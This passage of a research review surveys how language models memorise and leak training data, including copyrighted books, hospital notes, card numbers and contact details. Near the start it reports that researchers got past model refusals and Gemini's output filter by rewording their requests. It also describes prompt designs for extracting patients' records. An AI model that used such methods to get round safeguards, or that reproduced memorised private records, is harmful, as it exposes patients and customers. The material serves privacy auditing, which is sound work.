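Commercial services add further safeguards. An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text before the user sees it and can block passages that match protected works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

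| Model | Share of book recovered | Response to the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Refused until the researchers altered the wording |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Complied |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Complied |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Refused until the researchers altered the wording |

The cost for this book ranged from about $1.40 for GPT-4.1 to $120 for Claude. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their safety. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less.

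The safeguards interrupted some runs. Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty response with a link to a page about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused some requests for longer stretches of text. The researchers got past both by changing how they made the request. GPT-4.1 was the most resistant to extraction and stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. Starting from later chapters could also recover different text, so the 4.0% measures how much one procedure recovered rather than how much the model had stored.

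Filters have other limits for private records. One that looks for exact matches will miss near-copies and paraphrases. To recognise patients' notes, it would need some searchable form of those notes, which the hospital would then have to protect. If a developer releases the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November that year. Some evidence about newer models comes from software. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions exactly or almost exactly.

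### Famous text and a single patient's note

Famous books are a poor guide to how easily a patient's note can be recovered. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* appear all over the web, and repetition strongly increases memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. The procedure failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less well-known novel. A note that appears once in a large training set is probably more like *The Duchess War* than *Harry Potter*.

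Some of the text recovered from GPT-2 came from a single document, but it was repeated many times within that document. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings of this kind, each occurring between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the whole collection about 12 times, so even the least repeated string appeared in training about 120 times. A note that staff copy forward at every visit might come close to that if a hospital trains on its records many times, but a single letter would not.

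The Enron emails are the closest of these texts to private records because their senders wrote them for colleagues, not the public. But the archive has been public for years, and replies often quote earlier messages, so many passages may occur more than once. The recovery rates for these emails therefore may not apply to a hospital's notes.

Studies of commercial models can also underestimate memorisation, because researchers can confirm a match only if they find the text somewhere else. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs and found matches for 150, while their 9-terabyte collection had contained matches for only 70. Neither search could have confirmed a passage that existed only in a hospital's files, so if a commercial model had reproduced one, researchers would have counted it as invented text.

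## What models trained on patient notes reproduce

Researchers who train their own model on hospital notes can check its output against those notes. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* and recovered very little. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Researchers were training BERT on clinical notes and wanted to share the finished models. Lehman and colleagues asked whether sharing them would be safe if the notes still contained patients' names.

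### Early probes of a fill-in model

The notes came from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital database. Its curators had removed the names, so Lehman and colleagues gave each patient a new one, drawn at random from US government name lists. After training BERT on the notes, they gave it sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and recorded the probability it assigned to each condition as the missing text. They calculated an AUROC for each patient, which here is the probability that one of the patient's conditions scored higher than a condition the patient did not have.

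For diagnosis codes, the larger version of BERT scored 0.654, which is better than chance. But ranking conditions from most to least common, without using the patient's name, scored 0.926. An attacker would therefore have learned more from general disease statistics than from the model.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representation of a name paired with a condition. It scored 0.917 with the name and 0.932 without it, so it had mostly learned which conditions are common. Separate classifiers for each condition, which could not rely on how common the condition was, scored between 0.44 and 0.58.

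One possible reason is that only 0.3% of the sentences in these notes contain a patient's surname. Lehman and colleagues therefore trained another version with the patient's name at the start of every sentence, but the fill-in score hardly changed. They found clearer evidence of memorisation only after training a model on artificial sentences that each stated a patient's full name and one condition. Given a first name, that model assigned higher probability to the surnames of patients in its training data than to those of other patients, with an AUROC of 0.733.

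Lehman and colleagues also had BERT generate text, which it does badly. When the output of a BERT trained on the notes paired a patient's name with a condition, the patient really had the condition in 23.5% of cases, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had not been trained on them. The figure was only 4.2% for a version trained on notes with a name in every sentence, although it should have had the best chance of linking names to conditions. Lehman and colleagues called these results inconclusive, but still advised researchers to share only models trained on fully de-identified notes, because they expected more leakage from larger models and from models built to generate text.

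### Models that write notes

BERT's output is one reason the early tests found so little. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that testers can ask a next-token model to continue a passage, whereas a BERT model fine-tuned to find names in text can only return labels. The medical models that researchers now test are also larger, usually with 7 billion parameters or more, compared with about 340 million in the bigger version of BERT. Testers can prompt a next-token model with a whole paragraph of a note, which gives it far more to match than a name does.

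Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on Me-LLaMA, whose developers built it by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a general model, on hospital notes. They gave it the opening of a MIMIC-III note, let it write 500 tokens, and counted a match if any 30 consecutive tokens also appeared in the rest of the real note. Me-LLaMA produced a match in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2.

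The difference shows that Me-LLaMA learned a lot of wording from clinical notes, but it overstates how much the model stored about individual patients. Llama 2 had little exposure to this hospital's wording for a normal chest examination, whereas Me-LLaMA was trained on many thousands of such descriptions. A better comparison would use a model trained on other patients' notes from the same hospital. The test is also looser than Carlini and colleagues' definition, which requires the next 50 tokens to match exactly.

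### Fine-tuning on hospital records

Li and colleagues' second experiment used real identifying details. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 records of patients who had entered Yale New Haven hospitals through the emergency department. The model learned to list diagnoses from the history of the patient's illness and the laboratory results. The researchers trained only an adapter and kept the version with the lowest prediction error on records held out of training, and both steps should limit memorisation.

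With a 50-token prompt, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the record in 2.29% of cases, and the untuned model never did. With a 500-token prompt, the rates were 28.17% for the fine-tuned model and 7.24% for the untuned one. The untuned model had not been trained on these records, so it was probably copying phrases from the prompt that reappear later in the same record. Long prompts often contain such phrases. Fine-tuning therefore added closer to 21 percentage points than 28, and some of that is the hospital's standard wording.

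Li and colleagues used detection software to search 10,000 model responses for protected health information, which is health information that identifies a person and falls under the US privacy law HIPAA. They checked each item the software found against the patient's record and confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The figure of 3,192 is based on a broad definition that includes clinicians' names, so it is not a count of exposed patients. The researchers' invented example of a reproduced name is that of a doctor signing a report. A model can also guess an age, or copy a date from the prompt, without having memorised it. Names are much harder to guess, so the 901 names are the most worrying part of the count, though it would be more informative if it separated patients from staff.

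The researchers then read 200 responses chosen because they overlapped noticeably with the real records, and found 128 further sensitive details. Of these, 30 were items of protected health information that the software had missed, 23 of which were only the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition of protected health information, and included 19 mentions of alcohol or drug use and 32 mentions of a relative who had supplied the medical history. Because the researchers selected for overlap, the rate of sensitive details in this sample does not apply to all 10,000 responses.

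The model received text containing names and dates and learned to answer with lists of diagnoses. Szep and colleagues tested fine-tuned models and found that they can leak personal details that appear only in the inputs. A hospital therefore cannot treat a model as safe just because its intended output contains no names.

Li and colleagues also followed a medical version of Llama 3 through ten passes over the Yale records. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. The error on held-out records kept falling until the seventh, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked. The model reproduced 30 tokens in 7.53% of cases at that point and in 11.61% by the tenth pass. Stopping when accuracy was highest would therefore have avoided only about a third of the memorisation measured at the tenth pass.

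Further training on something else does not reliably remove memorised text either. Meditron-7B is a medical model trained on clinical guidelines and research abstracts. The researchers compared the passages it reproduced before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. By the published figures, the fine-tuned version still reproduced between 59% and 93% of the original passages, depending on the source and the length of the prompt. It also reproduced some new ones. For guidelines with long prompts, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were common to both. The guidelines and abstracts are public documents, and fine-tuning might remove patients' notes more readily. But a hospital that adapts a model to its notes and then fine-tunes it as an assistant has no reason to assume that this will erase them.

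### What an attacker has to know

Both of Li and colleagues' tests on patient records assume that the attacker already has part of the record, which most people who want to learn something about a patient do not have. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what someone could recover with less information.

The model was built by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, an average of 14 notes each. The notes came from 192 small family-medicine practices in the United States, covered 2019 to 2025, and still contained names and dates of birth. They totalled about a billion tokens, and the model was trained on all of them three times.

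The researchers then wrote six prompts for each patient they tested, with each prompt assuming a different level of knowledge. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for distinguishing patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without it.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 |
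| The same facts and the name | An acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same facts, the name and some medicines | A pharmacist or carer | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | Billing staff or a relative | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Those appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| All of that and the history of the illness | Someone with more of the note | 0.89 | 0.75 |

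Word-for-word copying also increased across the same series of prompts, from an average of 4.8% of the output with the first prompt to 85.6% with the last. After each prompt, the model wrote up to 1,000 tokens by greedy decoding, and the researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a 30-token match with that patient's own notes.

The appointment details, which a reminder email might contain, produced the largest increase. Given only those details, the model produced at least one match for 95.9% of patients. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so the details of the latest visit also led the model to reproduce text from earlier visits.

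Some of this increase may come from the form of the prompt. Appointment details come first in these notes, so the researchers could lay out the prompt like the start of a note and end it with the next heading. For the three lower levels, they listed the facts and added "patient note:". The appointment prompt is therefore close to the prefix tests of the previous section, and an attacker would need to know the layout as well as the facts. That is a small obstacle, since anyone with a copy of their own notes from the same practice has seen the layout.

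The model was also trained for longer than a careful developer would have allowed. Its prediction error on held-out notes was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 by the third, while its error on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. These final errors mean that the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 0.89 in notes it had trained on and 0.64 in other notes. Ronaghi and colleagues report the leakage only after the third pass. It would probably have been lower after one pass, although the gap between the two kinds of notes was already wide.

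Two other choices make the results hard to apply to a finished hospital product. First, the training notes contained identifying details, which gave the attacker something to search by. A hospital that removes those details before training takes away the most direct way to target a particular patient. Second, Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model before any chat training. Such training can hide stored text, as it did with ChatGPT, but they point out that it could also make a model more likely to answer a direct question about a patient. They present their findings as evidence that this kind of leakage can occur, not as an estimate of how much other models leak.

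### Standard wording and copied notes

Much of the text that the model reproduced is not specific to any one patient. A note about Ruth Calder, the invented patient from the first section, might include the line "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", as might the notes of thousands of other people. Ronaghi and colleagues wrote rules to recognise this templated text, including section headings, standard lists of absent symptoms, stamps showing who last reviewed an entry, and references to other parts of the note.

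With the appointment prompt, 36% of the copied tokens were templated overall. The share was about 87.5% in the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body, but most of the text copied from the history of the present illness and the past medical history was clinically informative and specific to the patient. A reviewer checked 100 passages of each type and agreed with the rules' classification of every templated passage and 94 of those marked as revealing, so the true share of templated text is probably a little above 36%.

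The researchers also searched every other patient's notes for each copied passage. They found 45.0% of the passages in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. They take this as further evidence that word-for-word matching exaggerates the harm, but shared wording can still disclose a private fact. For example, "major depressive disorder, single episode" appears in many people's records, but if the model writes it under Calder's name and she has the condition, it reveals her diagnosis. The 36% is therefore a better guide to how much of the copied text is harmless.

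Copying notes forward repeats a patient's private details in the training data. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both informative and specific to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. They conclude that copying forward probably increases memorisation.

The 37.5% alone does not show that copying passages forward makes a model more likely to reproduce them, because doctors may have copied the same share of the passages it did not reproduce. Experiments with planted near-copies are stronger evidence. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-copy can have up to 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy. Suppose a doctor describes an abusive marriage in a patient's first note and colleagues copy the paragraph into the next 13 notes with small edits. At that upper rate, the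 14 notes have the effect of 1 + 13 × 0.8 = 11.4 exact copies, or about 34 after three passes through the data.

The other 62.5% of these passages each came from only one note. This differs from the results for large web collections, where models seldom reproduced a passage that occurred only once. But by Morris and colleagues' estimate, this model had enough capacity to memorise roughly all of the notes, and it was trained on each one three times. Hospitals could reduce the risk by stopping staff from copying notes forward, but this evidence suggests that a model could still reproduce details written down only once.

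### Telling memory from inference

Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not, to separate what the model had memorised from what it inferred. Tonekaboni and colleagues faced the same difficulty with coded records.

The researchers chose 400 patients for each of six diagnoses (abortion, HIV, anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder). Half were in the training data and half were not, and in each half 100 patients had the diagnosis and 100 did not. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They removed any medicines that would have given the diagnosis away from the prompts, and excluded patients whose reason for visiting or history of the illness mentioned the diagnosis.

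At the three lower levels of knowledge, the model did about equally well for patients inside and outside the training data. The average difference in AUROC was at most 0.024, so what it got right was mostly inference. When the prompts included the appointment details, the average difference rose to 0.223. It was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, and the same prompts gave AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.50 for patients the model had never seen. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, so nearly all of the model's success on HIV came from having trained on the patients' notes.

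This AUROC is not comparable with the one in the BERT experiments. Lehman and colleagues ranked conditions within each patient, so a list of common diseases scored well. The same list would score 0.5 here, because Ronaghi and colleagues ranked patients for each condition and the list gives every patient the same score. The closest equivalent from Lehman and colleagues is their separate classifiers for each condition, which scored between 0.44 and 0.58.

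Among patients with HIV, the mix of men and women differed noticeably between those in the training data and those outside it. This imbalance is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.32 in AUROC, because the AUROC compares patients with and without HIV within each half, and those groups were well matched on sex.

The other diagnoses leaked less. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.78 for bipolar disorder, 0.68 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.67 for anxiety and 0.58 for depression. Anxiety and depression were common among the training patients (66% and 48%), so the model often mentions them whether or not the patient has them.

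More copying did not always mean more disclosure. The longest prompt produced the most word-for-word text, yet its AUROC for HIV was lower than that of the prompt with only the appointment details. The comparison is rough because the exclusions left a slightly different group of patients, but it suggests that a hospital should measure copying and disclosure separately.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether outputs disclosed a diagnosis, and a human annotator checked 300 of its verdicts. In that sample, GPT-5 missed no disclosures, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had treated a symptom, such as low mood, as proof of the disease. The researchers then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The published scores include these corrections. An audit that relied on GPT-5 alone would have reported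 far more disclosures than there were.

### How often a disclosure is true

The positive predictive value, the share of disclosures that are correct, tells a reader how likely a disclosed diagnosis is to be true. Ronaghi and colleagues report values of 0.98 for abortion and 1.00 for HIV when the model is given the appointment details.

These figures are based on few patients. The researchers calculated the predictive value and the AUROC only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis and clearly affirmed or denied it. For HIV this left 62 of 200 patients, 49 with HIV and 13 without. An AUROC of 0.82 and a predictive value of 1.00 imply that the model affirmed HIV for 31 of the 49 and for none of the 13. The predictive value for HIV was also 1.00 with the first prompt, which did not include a name, but the model affirmed HIV only three times with that prompt and happened to be right each time.

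Leaving out the other 138 patients also makes the model look better at identifying people with HIV. About 91 of the 200 had it, so the 31 disclosures cover roughly a third of them. If an output that does not mention HIV counts as no disclosure, the AUROC falls from 0.82 to about 0.67. For abortion, the published figures imply 58 correct disclosures among about 101 patients and one false disclosure among about 99. Counting outputs the same way lowers that AUROC from 0.91 to about 0.78. These are still serious leaks, because each correct disclosure concerns a real patient.

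The predictive value depends even more on how common the diagnosis is. About half of the patients in each test group had the diagnosis, which is useful for comparing groups but far from the normal rate. In the training data, 0.99% of patients had HIV, but even that is not the rate in an ordinary practice, because the researchers trained only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses.

If π is the share of people who have a condition, s the share of those people for whom the model discloses it (the sensitivity), and f the share of everyone else for whom it falsely does so (the false-positive rate), then

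positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which are close to the figures for abortion. Among 10,000 people, half of whom have the condition, it makes 2,500 true disclosures and 50 false ones, so 98% are true. If only 1% of the 10,000 have the condition, the same rates produce 50 true disclosures and 99 false ones, so only a third are true.

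For abortion, which appeared in the records of 7.79% of the training patients, the same calculation with the implied figures gives a predictive value of about 83%. The value for HIV is much less certain. The model made no false disclosures among the roughly 109 patients without HIV, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if its actual false-positive rate were 2.7%. At that rate and a prevalence of 1%, about one disclosure in nine would be true, whereas all would be true if the rate were zero.

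The low figures apply to someone who runs the model on every patient of a practice and believes every output. Someone curious about one particular patient usually has other information. If a relative already thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient has HIV, a disclosure from a model with 50% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate raises that to about 96%.

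## What is known about financial records

No bank or payment company appears to have published a test like those on patients' notes, in which researchers train a model on real records and then try to recover them. The nearest evidence comes from a public archive of business emails, artificial financial documents, a South Korean chatbot and numbers that researchers planted in other text. Banks and card networks have described several models trained on real transactions, but mostly to show how well the models predict events such as defaults and fraud.

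### Account numbers and notes

The findings on patients' notes are a reasonable guide to customers' messages, but account and card numbers differ because they are short, so a model has to get fewer tokens right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a 16-digit card number in full in about 19% of random samples, counting each digit as a token, compared with 4% for the 30-token note in the earlier example.

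Account numbers are close to random, so a model cannot work one out from general knowledge, and a correct number is strong evidence that the model stored it. The evidence is weaker for very short secrets, which a model can sometimes guess. In one experiment in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of planted secrets that carried less than about 9 bits of information (roughly 545 equally likely possibilities), but none of the 39 that carried more. The three-digit security code on a card is only just above that limit, while a full account number is far above it.

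The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others by a fixed formula, so a stranger can rule out most wrong guesses and test the rest by attempting a payment. A correct number can lead directly to fraud, although many payments also require an expiry date or security code. Because one wrong digit makes the number useless, exact matching is a better test for account numbers than for medical notes.

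### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to measure how well a model has memorised a number. They planted an invented string, called a canary, in the training data and then checked where the model ranked it by probability among all strings of the same form. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked it first out of a billion possible nine-digit combinations, and it was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

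The researchers turned this rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the true string).

A nine-digit number ranked first has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, the highest possible. A number ranked thousandth has an exposure of about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the possibilities in the order the model ranks them. Numbers the model has never seen have a median exposure of 1 bit.

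A top-ranked number does not necessarily appear in ordinary output. The canary starts with 2, but this model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. The researchers therefore wrote a search that extends the most probable partial numbers first. It found a canary of this kind with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Trying every possible 16-digit card number would have taken an ordinary graphics processor about 4,100 years.

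The model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store all 5 megabytes of the financial news it was trained on. The canary still ranked first when the researchers reduced each parameter to 8 bits, which made the model about a third the size of the compressed news. They had also stopped training when the error on held-out text was lowest, so overfitting does not explain the result.

### Card numbers in the Enron emails

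Carlini and colleagues looked for real card and social security numbers in the Enron archive. They trained a separate small model on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one such number. They removed attachments and the quoted text in replies, which reduces the chance that a number was memorised only because a thread repeated it. Of the ten numbers they examined, their search recovered two card numbers and one social security number.

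The model had partly stored some of the others, though anyone counting only complete recoveries would consider them safe. One unrecovered social security number had an estimated exposure of 22 bits, which would put it among the 240 or so most probable of a billion possibilities. Another had an exposure of 10 bits, which would put it among the most probable million or so.

The models in these experiments were an older type of network, each trained on a few megabytes of one person's data, and the attack needed the model's output probabilities, which many chatbots do not reveal. The recovery rate of three in ten is therefore not a reliable estimate for a current bank model.

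The same paper describes a test of a commercial product, which is closer to what a bank would need. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, was trained on the messages of millions of people. The researchers planted random word sequences in its training data between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest sequences left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only about 10. The sequences were made of words, not digits, but the test shows that a company can measure this risk without exposing a real customer's data.

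### Repeated contact details in newer models

Phone numbers and email addresses are the closest substitutes for account numbers in recent experiments. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 of them in fine-tuning data, with 1 to 50 copies of each. They then prompted four models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters with the text that came just before each phone number or email address.

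Llama 3.2 1B returned 16.4% of the details after 5 copies and 64.4% after 10. Gemma 3 1B returned almost none after 10 copies but 61.7% after 50. To rule out that some details were easier to memorise, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. It returned none after one copy, 36% after 5 and 90% after 10.

A bank that writes to a customer every month could produce 10 copies of an account number within a year. But extraction was probably easier in this experiment than it would be for most bank models, because Noor and colleagues trained their models to give the missing detail as the answer, which a model that sorts complaints or predicts defaults isn't trained to do. When they used differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a model, they recovered nothing, but the models became less accurate.

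Exposure was also a weaker guide here than in *The Secret Sharer*. In the 2018 experiments, extraction always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. In the new experiments, exposure distinguished extracted details from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.69. One likely reason is that Noor and colleagues ranked each detail against a set of unseen details from other records, not against every possible value in the same sentence. A bank that wants to know whether a model will reveal an account number should therefore try to extract the number as well as calculate its exposure.

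### Artificial bank documents and real hospital records

Szep and colleagues are unusual in testing both financial text and real medical text. Their financial set contains about 30,000 artificial documents, such as loan applications and insurance policies, in seven languages, and the model had to identify each document's type. The German hospital sets consist of 2,553 pathology reports, from which the model extracted facts about tumours, and 26,306 discharge summaries, for which it wrote follow-up plans. In all three sets, the personal details appeared only in the inputs.

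In the main test, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its next 25 tokens contained that name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. They ran the test with greedy decoding and, for the hospital records, with 32 random samples per prompt. They also counted outputs that contained a name from elsewhere in the same dataset, a looser measure because common names can match by chance.

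Most of the apparent leakage from the financial documents was present before fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B produced 3,402 correct names before fine-tuning on the documents and 3,601 afterwards, while the number of distinct names fell slightly. Artificial documents are full of predictable details such as "John Doe", which a model can produce without having seen the documents. Street addresses rose much more, from 577 to 990, and email addresses rose from 2,176 to 2,695.

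The set also contains card numbers, international bank account numbers and PINs, but the published results do not list them separately. They probably fall under "other", which also covers details such as phone numbers. Correct answers in that category fell from 342 to 295 after fine-tuning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a model stores account numbers, even though the documents used look like a bank's.

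The hospital results should also be compared with the untuned model's. On discharge summaries, the number of correct details of all kinds fell from 2,148 before fine-tuning to 1,378 afterwards, mainly because the tuned model stopped guessing postcodes. Each version got one name right with the ordinary prompt. With the first letter supplied, the untuned model got 25 names right, while the tuned model got between 29 and 36 in four training runs and 91 in the fifth, an outlier. On the pathology reports, neither version got a name right with greedy decoding.

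Larger models did not show the same increase. When given the first letter, Llama 3.1 8B produced 83 names before fine-tuning and 48 after, and Gemma 3 12B produced 90 before and 70 after. These models could already produce more names, and fine-tuning seems to have narrowed the range.

### Languages and repetition

In the financial documents, the model reproduced personal details more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, with Dutch and French mostly in between. The gaps were typically 2 to 4 percentage points and held across three training runs. Szep and colleagues warn that these gaps may not apply to real documents, because they could result from differences in how predictable the invented details were in each language.

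Repetition was only weakly linked to extraction in the discharge summaries, which seems to conflict with the steep rise that Noor and colleagues measured. The results differ partly because Noor and colleagues controlled the number of copies, as in the earlier experiments with planted text. They also made the detail the answer to the task, whereas a name in a discharge summary is irrelevant to the follow-up plan. An account number in a customer's messages is more like the name, unless the bank trains its model to fill in forms or draft letters that include the number.

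### Four protections compared

Szep and colleagues compared four ways to reduce leakage. Differential privacy and regularisation work during fine-tuning, and regularisation does so by penalising the model for giving high probability to chosen personal details. Unlearning and preference training come after fine-tuning. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model to give some of the names a lower probability. Preference training shows the model pairs of passages, one with personal details and one with those details masked, and rewards the masked one.

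The table gives averages over several runs of Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries, except for the untuned model, which has one result. The task score measures how closely the follow-up plans match the real ones, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Task score | Correct names, given the first letter | Distinct names from any record, without the first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.52 | 25 | 719 |
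| Fine-tuned, no protection | 0.72 | 46 | 1,081 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 273 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 1,161 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 1,007 |

Regularisation is missing because the researchers ran it only once on these records. It failed badly. The model produced 6,841 correct names when given the first letter, although only 142 of them were distinct.

The researchers' conclusion that even the best method removes only about 40% of direct memorisation may be too pessimistic. Differential privacy reduced the count from 46 to 27, but the untuned model scored 25 without having trained on the records. Most of the remaining 27 could therefore be guesses, which no protection applied to the hospital's data would remove.

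The ranking of the methods changed with model size. In single runs on Llama 3.1 8B, preference training cut correct names from 48 to 3, compared with 50 under differential privacy. But preference training may only hide the names, as chat training hid ChatGPT's stored text. On the financial documents, preference training reduced correct names from 3,601 to 2,616 but also lowered accuracy from 87% to 79%.

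### The Lee Luda chatbot

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. The Korea Times (2021) reported that its answers included the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had submitted their private conversations to another Scatter Lab product, a dating-advice app.

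The privacy regulator's findings do not clearly confirm that the chatbot disclosed account numbers. *South Korea*, a detailed description of the investigation published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists names, mobile phone numbers and addresses among the details that Scatter Lab had failed to delete or encrypt, but does not mention account numbers. The claim therefore rests on press reports.

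The case is also weak evidence of memorisation. Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, but the chatbot selected its replies from a database of 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties rather than composing them. If a reply contained an account number, the chatbot had most likely sent someone's original message. Deleting that message from the database would have stopped the chatbot from sending it, without changing the model.

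In April 2021 the regulator found eight violations. The Asia Business Daily, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports a fine and a penalty totalling 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. The regulator's main finding, on consent, was that a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms was not enough to inform users that their messages would train a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had published 1,431 messages with its models on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. Users brought a class action, and according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ruled in June 2025 and the case is under appeal.

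Payment details have also leaked from an AI service through an ordinary software fault, a leak that keeping those records out of training would not have prevented. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers to other people for nine hours, as The Korea Times reported in *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023).

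### Models trained on transactions

More banks are building models on real payment histories. *EventGPT* (2026) lists models from Nubank, Revolut and Visa, and says that Starling Bank in Britain plans to deploy one in 2027, trained on 15 billion of its own transactions. *CADENCE* (2026) also mentions the fraud-detection company Featurespace. None of these companies appears to have published a test of whether its model can reproduce a customer's history.

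Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) is the most natural candidate for a memorisation test because it generates a cardholder's future transactions from past ones. A tester could enter the first part of a history from the training data and see whether the model produces the next payment. Many people shop at the same supermarket every week, so the model could predict a payment correctly without having memorised it. The tester would therefore also have to run the test on similar cardholders outside the training data.

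Researchers have made this comparison for medical histories recorded as sequences of coded events. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a model reconstructed histories better when it had more context, but it did about as well for patients outside the training data as for those in it. The only clear sign of memorisation was a weak trace, across a group of patients, of labels that the researchers had assigned at random. These results are the best available indication of what a similar audit of a transaction model might find, although payment histories contain merchant names and free text, which coded medical histories do not.

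Revolut's model, PRAGMA, has little capacity to store whole user histories. Its largest version has a billion parameters and was trained on 207 billion tokens from 26 million user records, or about 8,000 tokens per record. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give PRAGMA about 140 bits per record even if it stored nothing else. That is too little to have memorised the average history, but the model could still have stored parts of a few unusual ones.

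How a company prepares the data affects which unusual details a model could store. *TREASURE*, the other Visa model, merges rare merchants under shared identifiers to keep the list of merchants manageable, which also means that it cannot name a small clinic that only a few cardholders visited. Ostroukhov and colleagues did no such pruning for PRAGMA, because they wanted the model to learn from the full variety of Revolut's data. They replaced amounts with ranges but kept text such as payment descriptions, which the model learned to reconstruct when it was hidden. Someone with access to the original training version could in principle hide a payment in a known customer's history and ask the model to fill it in. This would not work with the version that returns only a numerical summary or a score.

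The clearest public statement that a financial model's parameters might reveal its training data comes from Bloomberg, which sells financial data and trained a language model on a collection that included news articles, company filings and press releases. *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains that the company kept the parameters private partly because people who have a model's parameters can extract long passages of its training text, so releasing the model could amount to releasing the collection. It adds that even limited access for researchers would carry a risk of leaks. Bloomberg was protecting a commercial asset rather than customers' privacy, but the same reasoning applies to a bank that trains a text-generating model on its customers' messages.

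## Testing whether a person's record was used in training

A model can reveal that a person's record was in its training data even if it returns only a diagnosis or a credit score and so cannot reproduce the record. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on new ones. Someone who already has a record can use this difference to judge whether a model was trained on it, a method called membership inference.

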